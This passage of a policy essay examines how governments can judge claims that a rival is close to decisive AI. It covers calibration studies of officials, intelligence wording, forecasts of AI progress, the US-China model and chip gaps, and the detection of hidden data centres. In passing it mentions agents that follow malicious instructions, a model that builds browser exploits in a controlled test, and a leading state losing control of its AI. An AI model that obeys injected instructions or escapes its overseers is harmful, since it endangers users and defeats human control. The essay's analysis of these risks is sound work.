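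His advice to find out whether there is a race is also sound, but it may be harder to follow with AI. Photographs could settle the missile gap dispute because missile sites have a recognisable shape and the dispute was mainly about how many there were. A photograph of a data centre does not show what its owner is training or how well the result works. Bollfrass found that analysts did worse with programmes that were large and complex, also produced civilian energy, or relied heavily on imports. Many national AI efforts are likewise large and complex, have civilian uses, and rely heavily on imports. He also found that international inspections helped, but AI has no equivalent of the IAEA.

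A rival's denial may not settle the question either. In 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and it did, but Moscow had no way to check. According to Belfield, Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans would cheat and went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history.

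## Experiments and scored forecasts on how well officials judge threats

A government usually gets its credence from officials, who tell it that they are 90 per cent sure or that something is "very likely". It can put such a statement straight into a calculation only if the officials are well *calibrated*, meaning that nine in ten of the claims they call 90 per cent likely are true, and six in ten of those they call 60 per cent likely. One famous mistake doesn't show that officials are badly calibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated official is wrong about one in ten of the claims they call 90 per cent likely. To measure calibration, researchers need hundreds of judgements whose answers they can check.

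### A survey of nearly 2,000 officials

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman published the largest open collection of such judgements in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partners, all attending advanced military courses in Canada, Europe or the United States. Each estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, which gave him 63,130 judgements. Most statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, but others were forecasts.

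Statements that officials gave a 90 per cent chance were true 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. Officials who claimed complete certainty were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. About two thirds of them scored worse than they would have by answering "50 per cent" to everything.

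Errors of this size would make an official far too confident in a four-step argument. An official who is 90 per cent sure of each step, given the steps before it, will put the probability of the whole argument at 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. If each step is true only 57 per cent of the time, the actual probability is about 11 per cent.

Friedman also tested whether the errors leaned in one direction. For example, he asked half of the participants for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100 per cent. Across 280 such pairs, they added up to 110 per cent on average, and 244 pairs exceeded 100. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, and he thinks this may contribute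 to threat inflation.

Strictly, he measured a tendency to believe whatever statement the question contains. Officials asked whether a rival is years behind would presumably be too ready to believe that as well. But governments mostly ask their agencies about dangers, so in practice the tendency will often lead officials to overestimate threats. If the wording of the questions added 5 percentage points to each of the four illustrative credences, their product would rise from 0.048 to 0.074 without any new evidence.

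Friedman had a randomly chosen group of participants spend about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier groups had been. This improved their accuracy, almost entirely by making them more cautious. He could test each person only once, so he does not know whether the effect lasts.

The main limitation is that the officials answered a survey without staff, secret reports or much reason to think hard, so the results describe first impressions. Friedman answers that first impressions influence later analysis, and that leaders often decide on little else. He recommends treating an outcome that seems unlikely as closer to 40 per cent than to 10. This advice suits a survey in which a large share of the statements were true, but it is harder to apply to an emergency, because most alarming claims about rivals do not start with even odds. It would raise the illustrative 5 per cent to something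 near 40.

### Forecasts by Canadian analysts

A study of real intelligence reports found nearly the opposite. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that fifteen Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Experts from outside the unit later judged what had happened.

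The analysts put the probability on the correct side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases. Their main fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes found that the forecasts would have matched events better if the analysts had said 90 per cent instead of 75, and 100 per cent instead of 90. The analysts were most underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policy-makers.

Mandel and Barnes had to leave out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the wording was too vague to tell whether the event had occurred. They also left out forecasts that used words like "could" without a number. To check whether these exclusions had made the analysts look more accurate than they were, they scored the missing cases as partial hits or coin tosses, and the average error rose only slightly. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, converted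 2,013 verbal forecasts into numbers and again found that the forecasts had good accuracy but were underconfident.

American results are more mixed. A study by MITRE, a non-profit research company that works for the US government, found that the forecasts in ten published intelligence products, including two National Intelligence Estimates, were reasonably well calibrated. But Friedman cites work by Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner, who scored 99 forecasts by US analysts and found them overconfident on some subjects, underconfident on others and poorly calibrated overall.

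### How both results can be true

The Canadian analysts could not have been very overconfident, because someone who is right 94 per cent of the time is overconfident by only 6 points even if they claim certainty every time. The officials in Friedman's survey were right much less often, so expressing the same certainty made them far more overconfident.

The Canadian analysts also had easier questions, or at least questions about the nearer future. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, point out that 96 per cent of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year, and that the analysts answered more than half of them almost perfectly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had earlier found political experts badly overconfident, but many of their forecasts covered five years or more, and they knew that nobody would hold them to account. Mandel and Barnes's experts rated 55 per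 cent of the Canadian questions as "harder", but only after the outcomes were known, and Tetlock and Mellers question what the experts were comparing them with.

How the forecasts were produced probably mattered too. The Canadians wrote about regions they knew, consulted colleagues, and had to defend each number to a manager who could change it. Friedman's participants answered dozens of questions on many subjects, alone and in one sitting.

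The difference is large enough to change a decision. If about half of the survey's statements were true, a 90 per cent judgement from one of Friedman's officials has a likelihood ratio of about 57 to 43, or 1.3, and would raise the illustrative credence in an emergency from about 5 per cent to 6. If the Canadian analysts were equally accurate about events that happened and events that didn't, one of their forecasts above 50 per cent has a ratio of 94 to 6, or nearly 16, and would raise the same credence to 44 per cent.

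A ratio of 16 is too much to expect for a claim about decisive AI. An agency could copy the Canadian procedure, with named analysts, numbers and a sceptical manager, but the Canadians were forecasting events in a familiar region, where most questions had an answer within months. A cabinet discussing a rival's secret laboratory over a weekend would be closer to Friedman's participants, though better informed. Analysts might well match the Canadians on short-term, observable questions, such as whether the rival will finish a certain data centre by June.

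### What "likely" means

Many officials give no probability when they judge a threat. In 1951 a CIA estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped write it, later asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. In 1961 American military planners gave an invasion of Cuba by exiles about a 30 per cent chance of succeeding, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". He took this as encouragement, and the invasion failed at the Bay of Pigs.

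The United States has since tried to fix the vocabulary. Intelligence Community Directive 203, in its 2015 version, assigns each of seven expressions a range of probabilities. The last column of the table gives average readings from a 1990 review by Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz, which Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) use in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. (The figure for "remote" is really for "almost never".)

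| Expression | Range in the directive | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | 1–5% | 3% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 8% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 16% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 69% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 85% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 86% |

On average, readers make almost no distinction between "very likely" and "almost certain", which the directive defines separately, and they take "unlikely" to mean a lower probability than the directive assigns it. Individual readers' interpretations vary more than these averages show. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built scales based on how people already use such words, and found that readers understood them better than the official American and British scales.

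Even a reader who has memorised the directive learns only a range from the word "likely". It covers both 0.56 and 0.79, so a government can't tell from it whether a measure with a threshold of 0.60 is justified. The directive also bars analysts from stating a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, though Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) note in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define "confidence".

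### What numbers do to readers and writers

Intelligence officials have often resisted stating probabilities as numbers, partly because they fear that a figure will look scientific and make leaders more willing to act on a guess. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested whether this happens with 407 national security officials at two American military colleges. In one scenario, ISIS was holding three American aid workers in a Syrian town, and special forces had rehearsed a rescue. Some officials read that the hostages were "likely" to be in a certain compound and that, if they were, the soldiers were "very likely" to get them out alive. Others read the same scenario with 65 per cent and 80 per cent in place of those phrases.

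At one college, where 199 people read only this scenario, numbers made officials more cautious. Average support for the rescue raid fell from 5.33 to 4.52 on a seven-point scale, and support for waiting for more information rose from 3.14 to 4.11. At the other college, where 208 people read three different scenarios, numbers made no significant difference overall, although support for the raid in this scenario fell by about the same amount. So numbers did not make officials more reckless, but the evidence that they make officials more cautious in general is weaker.

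The experiment did not establish why support fell, but one possible reason is that numbers can be multiplied. The chance of finding the hostages and bringing them home alive was 0.65 × 0.8, or 52 per cent, which sounds much worse than "likely" followed by "very likely". If that is the reason, giving numbers should have an even larger effect in an argument with four steps.

In a second experiment, officials had to produce the probabilities themselves. Those who used percentages gave more extreme answers than those who chose from seven verbal expressions, and their average error was 14 per cent greater. The extra error came mainly from the weakest forecasters, and using numbers made no significant difference among officials who scored better than the median. A government could therefore reasonably ask for numbers, provided it also trains and scores the people who supply them. Most intelligence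 organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are, according to Mandel and Irwin (2021) in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*.

### Blame for the last mistake

Agencies that don't score their forecasts learn mainly from scandals. Critics blamed American intelligence for missing the threat before the September 2001 attacks, and then for reporting weapons in Iraq that did not exist. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this "accountability ping-pong". An analyst punished for one kind of error can most easily protect herself by making the opposite one, without getting any better at telling real threats from imaginary ones.

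A simple model shows what she gives up. In it, an agency scores every situation for signs of danger and raises the alarm when a score exceeds a cut-off. Scores follow a bell curve, and real threats score on average 1.5 standard deviations higher than harmless situations. The table applies the model to the thousand situations used earlier, 48 of which are real emergencies.

| Agency | Threats caught (of 48) | False alarms (of 952) |
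|---|---|---|
| Before any scandal | 37 | 216 |
| After blame for a missed threat (lower cut-off) | 43 | 382 |
| After blame for a false alarm (higher cut-off) | 24 | 64 |
| With better analysis (gap of 2.5 instead of 1.5) | 43 | 101 |

The second and fourth agencies catch the same number of threats, but the second raises nearly four times as many false alarms. An inquiry that counts only missed threats would rate them equally. A leader who hears an alarm also needs to know which past scandal the agency is reacting to, because about one in ten alarms from the second agency is correct, compared with about one in four from the third.

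Tetlock and Mellers think the two errors deserve unequal blame. Common scoring rules weight them equally, but an analyst whose only mistake was missing a world war "should not expect public acclaim". They criticise agencies for moving the cut-off in response to the last embarrassment instead of basing it on the harm each error would do.

Training can cause the same swing. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that telling all analysts to beware of overconfidence may make them underconfident. Friedman's two-minute lesson helped people who were much too sure of themselves, but it would probably have made the Canadian analysts' forecasts worse.

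### Exercises about AGI

None of these studies asked officials about a rival's AI. The closest substitute is RAND's series of "Day After AGI" exercises, in which policy-makers, researchers and people from industry play advisers to an American president in a crisis. Girven reports that the team had run 52 of these sessions by October 2025, each about two hours long.

RAND has described six sessions that used a Chinese moonshot scenario. Players first read an intelligence report saying that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. Later they learned that an American company claimed to have already reached AGI and wanted government support.

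All the players had the same reports, but their advice differed depending on how much time they thought was left to respond, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought that whoever reached AGI first would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, fast enough to bypass the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who put safety first would have given up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

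These discussions had no control groups or correct answers, so they can't show whether anyone judged well. They do reveal that officials can mean different things by "AGI", a problem that better calibration would not fix. If one official says there is a 70 per cent chance that China will have AGI in a year, and another says 20 per cent, they may agree entirely about Chinese technology but define AGI differently. The average of their numbers would then not be the probability of any specific event. The Canadian coders had the same difficulty with a fifth of their forecasts, even though those concerned ordinary political events. Before asking for a probability, a government should therefore replace "AGI" with something observable, such as a system that can do a named list of jobs without supervision.

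The exercises also suggest that officials who believe in a first-mover advantage can lower their standard of evidence without noticing. Players who think the first country to reach AGI will dominate the rest also think there is no time to test that belief. RAND's players seem to have recognised part of this problem, since they wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether such an advantage was real.

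### Forecasts of AI progress

The recent record of AI forecasts is a strong argument against discounting every alarming one, as Friedman's results might tempt a government to do. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen.

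Some forecasters greatly underestimated AI progress. In 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Although he was more optimistic than most forecasters, AI had reached 94 per cent by September of that year. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar award. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI had solved one. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

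Some evidence points the other way. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists well-known public predictions, and by September only one of the five whose dates had passed had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site is unsigned, and five cases are very few. Its result is also compatible with Todd's, because the site collects the boldest claims, which can miss their dates even when the typical forecast is much too slow.

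Todd's cases are not independent, because underestimating one trend can make a dozen forecasts wrong at once. Forecasters may also now overcorrect. He scores forecasts about technology in general, not about any country's secret programme. His evidence is a reason to think it more likely that a rival could be close, since everyone may be closer than expected, but it does not show whether the rival is trying or what its government would do if it succeeded. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now, which may even be a reason to doubt that success would be quickly decisive.

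Suppose a government halves every alarming estimate to guard against overconfidence. The illustrative credence that the rival is near falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and the credence in the whole emergency claim falls from 0.048 to 0.024. But if its analysts' forecasts had been too slow, like those of most forecasters Todd scored, and the right figure for nearness was 0.45, the credence in the whole claim should have been 0.072. The government would then wrongly reject the trade controls considered earlier, which 0.072 just justifies because their threshold was a little under 0.07. The air raid, with a threshold of 0.66, would be unjustified with or without the discount.

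## What can be observed of a rival's AI programme

Officials can judge a rival's AI programme better from what the rival publishes, buys and builds than from first impressions. Much of this evidence is public, but it mainly helps them assess whether the rival is trying and whether it is close to succeeding. The United States and China are the main case, and officials in Washington and Beijing can interpret the same evidence quite differently.

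### Whether China is trying

China is certainly trying to lead in AI. Its 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, puts AI first among "frontier technologies", ahead of quantum computing and fusion (CNAS, *Red Lines*, 2026). In March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community judged in its Annual Threat Assessment that China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030.

A country can lead in AI without building AGI. Under the AI+ initiative of August 2025, the Chinese government wants AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A country could meet these adoption targets with systems much weaker than AGI. In a study for CNAS, Stokes considered four interpretations of China's aims and found some truth in all of them. He concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim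 that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said for years that the company's goal is AGI. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary objective, and by September he was talking about superintelligence. Such statements also help to attract investors and staff. How much they reveal about the state depends on how far the Communist Party controls the companies. CNAS argues that the party "collapses the boundaries" between state, military and private sector. If so, a company's goal could quickly become a national one.

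Military writing is weaker evidence. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and the army's newspaper has since carried articles about AGI and future war. Officers would write such articles whether their country planned to build AGI or feared that the Americans would build it first, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argued that nobody was yet racing, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies gave away many of their best models. They also cited Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither Chinese rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment showed that China was racing to AGI.

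Chinese companies still publish models with *open weights*, which anyone can download and run. Moonshot, a Beijing company, did so with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Open publication is moderate evidence against a secret sprint, because a state racing to build a decisive weapon would be unlikely to let a company give it to the enemy. The evidence is not stronger because CNAS warns that free Chinese models make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, which could be a reason to publish them, and a company could also publish its second-best model and keep the best. If all the leading Chinese laboratories suddenly stopped publishing, that would be a warning sign like the one Flyorov noticed in 1942, although companies also keep models closed to make money.

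A Chinese analyst can find many public statements suggesting that the United States is trying to win an AI race. The White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI plan, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued that democracies should develop AGI before authoritarian states do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum knew about these statements but still concluded that there was no race, because they gave more weight to what governments were doing than to what people said. American analysts might have avoided the mistaken belief in a missile gap if they had treated Khrushchev's boasts in the same way.

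### How far behind Chinese models are

Most public estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI compare open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the comparison gives a rough idea of the gap.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score on a general index of ability. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average gap since January at four months. The gap seems to be wider in hacking and other cyber skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that estimate for GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. The British government's AI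 Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025.

Part of the variation in the reported gap comes from timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the leader when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The gap then grew by a day every day because nobody published a better open model. If Chinese companies released a model 64 days behind the leader every three months, the reported gap would swing between about two months and five, even though their underlying rate of progress relative to the leader hadn't changed. A government could easily panic when a model is released and relax too much just before the next release.

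The real gap may be larger than the gap in scores. Chinese developers train some models on the outputs of American ones. This method, *distillation*, makes it much cheaper to catch up but may not help them take the lead. Developers anywhere can also tune a model to do well on familiar tests. The comparison also covers only publicly available models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones, which could make the real gap larger or smaller, depending on which country is keeping more back.

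Benchmarks also go out of date. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark suits a particular era, so a fixed set will misjudge the gap over time. When a test becomes too easy, all the strong models score near the maximum and the gap seems to vanish. They also write that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 model for economically valuable work, despite the excitement about it in January 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that Anthropic's customers pay for. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind at its release and Kimi K3 was 95, a difference that barely reflects such a large change in usefulness.

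CNAS would rather ask what Chinese models can do than how far behind they are. This approach suits threats such as cyberattack. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Such attacks endanger people with an unpatched browser whether or not an American model could build them faster.

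The US government has been slow to run its own tests of this kind. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, according to CNAS, each weeks or months after the model's release. One finding was that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. That is a good reason for government offices not to use the models, but it is not evidence that China is close to AGI.

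Even a perfect measure of the gap between the two countries would not show how near either is to a decisive capability. A rival could be three months behind the leader whether AGI is one year away or twenty.

### Chips tell a different story

China looks much further behind in computing power than in test scores. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a roughly sevenfold gap. They also estimate that new capacity worldwide is growing about 2.5 times a year. Sevenfold growth at that rate takes a little over two years, so a rough estimate based on chips would put China two years behind, compared with three to seven months based on test scores.

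Both estimates could be right. American companies use many of their chips to serve customers and divide the rest among competing laboratories, while distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs. Which estimate matters more depends on what it would take to reach a decisive capability. If it took enormous experiments, China would be badly short of chips, but the shortage would matter less if it took one good idea that a spy could steal.

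Restricting a rival's access to chips widens the gap in computing power, but it may also make the rival's total harder to estimate. Chinese companies have a reason to hide smuggled chips and to rent computing power abroad, which is why the American rule of November 2026 covered data centres that supply them. They also have a reason to buy from Huawei, whose sales are harder for outsiders to count than imports from Nvidia.

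These figures would worry a planner in Beijing much more than one in Washington, because China's rival has seven times the computing power, better published models and perhaps even better ones that outsiders have not seen. If a rival's being close to a decisive capability were enough to justify emergency measures, China would have a stronger case than the United States.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

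Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI capability as a series of numbered levels. People who want to race seem to assume that whoever reaches a certain level can dominate everyone on the level below. It seems more likely that a state at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, the important question is how large a lead anyone can get.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to expect small leads. Catching up is usually cheaper than pushing ahead, partly because of distillation. A state that falls behind can steal the leader's model, since AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five proposed security levels, and only the highest would stop a determined major government. It can also sabotage the leader's work. A software advantage takes time to become a military one because the state still has to build hardware such as drones. They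 cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whose study of earlier general-purpose technologies suggests that AI would not quickly bring military dominance.

The strongest counterargument is that AI could take over AI research. Suppose the leader reaches that point three months before its rival, and its research then runs ten times as fast. By the time the rival gets there, the leader will have done work that would have taken thirty months at the old speed. A gap that looked trivial on Raschka's chart could grow to many levels. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligence to give a decisive economic and military advantage, has something like this in mind.

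Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that this could happen. They answer that such rapid progress would make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no state would have a decisive advantage. This lowers the credence that the rival's government would dominate everyone, but it is little comfort to the other countries, which would have to deal with an uncontrolled superintelligence.

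Nuclear weapons are a stronger obstacle. A state that wanted to override all resistance would have to stop other nuclear powers from retaliating, and a few surviving missiles would be enough to destroy its largest cities. Suppose a country has 60 launchers, and an AI-assisted attack has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attack would destroy all 60 less than 5 per cent of the time and leave three on average. The attacker would need a success rate of about 99.8 per cent per launcher to have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all.

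The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that each weapon would survive or fail independently. An AI that broke into the command system might disable every launcher at once, and one that learned to track submarines might find the whole fleet. James Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence. His doubt is especially relevant here because, without a usable definition, nobody can test whether such a system would defeat nuclear deterrence. That is a reason to assign the claim a middling probability, and a leader who feels certain either way should have to explain why.

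Governments may fear losing their deterrent well before that happens. The U.S. Intelligence Community thinks Chinese officials probably fear that Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, will make Washington more willing to start military action. If AI seemed likely to make such a shield work, Beijing might treat it as nearly decisive, whatever American engineers thought.

### What the winner would do

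Little direct evidence supports the fourth claim, that the rival would use a decisive capability to destroy other states' independence. CNAS argues from the nature of the Chinese Communist Party, which it says treats AI as an instrument of political control, economic dominance and great-power competition. That is a reasonable basis for expecting China to use AI to gain influence, but ending other countries' independence would be a much more extreme step.

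CNAS notes that President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. A government would agree to this whether it wanted a stable balance or was trying to gain time. American intelligence agencies believe that Beijing regards the United States and its allies as aggressors. If they are right, many of China's preparations could come from fear, but they would look much the same if they came from ambition.

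### What laboratories have not released

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found them in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly told the US government and are withholding their methods and the exact dates. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new American standards for *post-quantum* cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

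A foreign analyst studying American AI could not have learned of these weaknesses from the scores of released models, import records or satellite photographs, though any spy agency would have wanted to know about them. A strategically important capability can therefore exist for weeks or months before outsiders know about it, and this one could have stayed secret for longer if the companies and the government had wanted to exploit it.

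In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out the principles of public-key cryptography, which now protects most online payments. The British government kept this secret until 1997, but academics in the United States made the same discoveries within a few years, so the secret soon gave Britain little advantage. Secrecy may bring little lasting advantage now, too. Two companies found weaknesses independently, and they warn that American laboratories "are not the only research labs". A Chinese laboratory a few months behind might soon find them, or might already have done so.

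The episode also shows how a capability can be strategic without being decisive. A state that could break widely used encryption might learn a great deal about its rivals, but that would not by itself let it impose its will on them. Its rivals could also change their encryption. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by mid-2027.

The first public sign came on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of sensitive government systems to switch to the new standards faster. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), officials saw no immediate threat, and a deadline for the switch was already due on 1 January. An analyst in Beijing who had only this announcement could have attributed it to the deadline, a breakthrough in quantum computing, a foreign attack or a discovery by an American AI.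 Three days later, the companies confirmed that the government had been referring to their findings.

Beijing now knows that Washington had advance notice of the weaknesses, but not how much. It can't verify that American agencies used that time only to protect their own systems. Washington would have the same worry if two Chinese companies had made the announcement.

### Hidden data centres

The models that found the weaknesses were secret, but there is no reason to think the buildings they ran in were. Some people fear that a rival could also hide a whole data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews how well outsiders could find one, measuring its size in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

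| Size (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually large cooling plant for the size of the building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Satellites can find most of the largest data centres if nobody disguises them. The evidence is a single study, in which a computer program searched satellite images and found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger one would be difficult to conceal.

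Once a building has been found, observers still have to work out what it is used for. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that satellite pictures can distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest adding suppliers' records, news reports and social media posts, since a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. They accept that a site that was underwater or otherwise well hidden would be hard to detect with these methods.

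*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines an underwater site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which might stay completely hidden once it was running. Satellites watching shipyards and cable-laying vessels would have a much better chance of spotting the work needed to build, connect and repair it. A site in a disused mine would be easier to maintain. Both kinds of site are easiest to detect during construction, so a government that starts searching only after a scare may be too late.

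Chips can also be traced. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million are in China's total, and the other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. They expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further tracing, which gives a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Most of those chips are probably not hidden, because owners that researchers haven't identified may not be concealing anything.

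A state could also spread its chips over hundreds of small sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that even 16 H100s with their cooling would use about as much electricity as 20 American homes, day and night. A utility could easily notice this load unless a larger customer on the same meter masked it. Utilities have found similar loads before. Cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing power at some 4,000 sites at the peak, and the power company cut annual theft by more than 80 per cent after comparing readings from different parts of its network.

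Parshall's method would work well for a government checking its own territory, or for countries that had agreed to share data. It is much less useful for spying, because it depends on meter readings that Chinese power companies will not give to the United States. Finding sites hidden behind larger customers' meters would also require inspections, possibly as many as 30,000 a year in the United States.

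A hidden cluster would probably be small compared with the known ones. One with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have about half a per cent of the world's advanced AI chips. To surprise everyone, its owners would have to achieve something that the leading companies had not achieved with far more chips. A new method might make that possible, but a government that had one would find it easier to use it secretly in part of a known data centre.

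### Other explanations for suspicious signs

A satellite image of a windowless building with heavy cooling, a new substation and guards at the gate could show a secret AI laboratory, a commercial data centre, a telephone exchange or a cryptocurrency mine. The United States alone has at least 137 such mines, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts.

The chance that a suspicious building is a secret AI laboratory depends as much on the number of innocent buildings as on how suspicious it looks. Suppose a country has 1,000 large sites with heavy cooling, and one of them is the secret laboratory. The laboratory certainly has guards, but so do one in twenty of the others, or about 50 sites. A guarded site therefore has only about a 2 per cent chance of being the laboratory, even though guards are twenty times as common at secret laboratories as elsewhere. Someone who claims to have found a secret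 site should be able to point to a sign that innocent sites rarely show, such as a delivery of smuggled chips.

### When finding nothing counts

An empty search is more reassuring the higher the chance, d, that it would have found a real project. As in the earlier example of intercepted messages, the likelihood ratio is 1 − d. The table applies this to a government that starts with a 10 per cent credence in a covert project, using illustrative values of d.

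| Suspected project | Chance that the search would find it | Credence after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| New site with 100,000 chips | 0.9 | 1.1% |
| Disguised site with 10,000 chips | 0.5 | 5.3% |
| Site with 1,000 chips | 0.1 | 9.1% |
| Secret model in a known data centre | 0 | 10% |

A search that finds nothing should be very reassuring about a huge new site, but it is not evidence against a secret model in a familiar building. Neither reassurance nor suspicion about one kind of project carries over to another.

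The government also needs a way to estimate d. It could ask its analysts to find data centres in its own country, or an ally's, using only the kinds of evidence they have about the rival, and count how many they miss. The public has less evidence because intelligence agencies keep most of their discoveries secret, so the lack of newspaper reports about a hidden Chinese site is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

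### The 2026 threat assessment

The Annual Threat Assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community's main public account of the dangers facing the country, has a short section on AI. It calls China "the most capable competitor" and describes how China is spreading AI at home and abroad using government money, large datasets and a big pool of talent. It also says that leadership in AI gives the United States a "first-mover advantage", and that other powers' progress is challenging American economic competitiveness and national security.

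The AI section does not estimate how far behind China is, when anyone might build AGI, or whether a lead could become decisive. By contrast, the quantum computing section makes clear that no country has yet built a machine able to break current encryption. The assessment supports the claim that China is trying to lead, but offers very little support for the other steps in an argument for emergency measures.

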